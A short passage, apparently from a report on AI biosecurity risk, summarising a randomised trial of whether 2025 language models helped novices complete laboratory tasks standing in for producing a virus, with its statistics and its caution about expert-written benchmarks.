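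A laboratory trial came closer to real use and found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks. Both groups had the internet and a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the group without them.

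So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant among all participants. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate a model's usefulness to novices because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Free-answer tests share this weakness because they omit the answer options but still supply a well-worded question. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These participants also used the leading models of 2025, so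 neither study shows how much a small model would help a novice.
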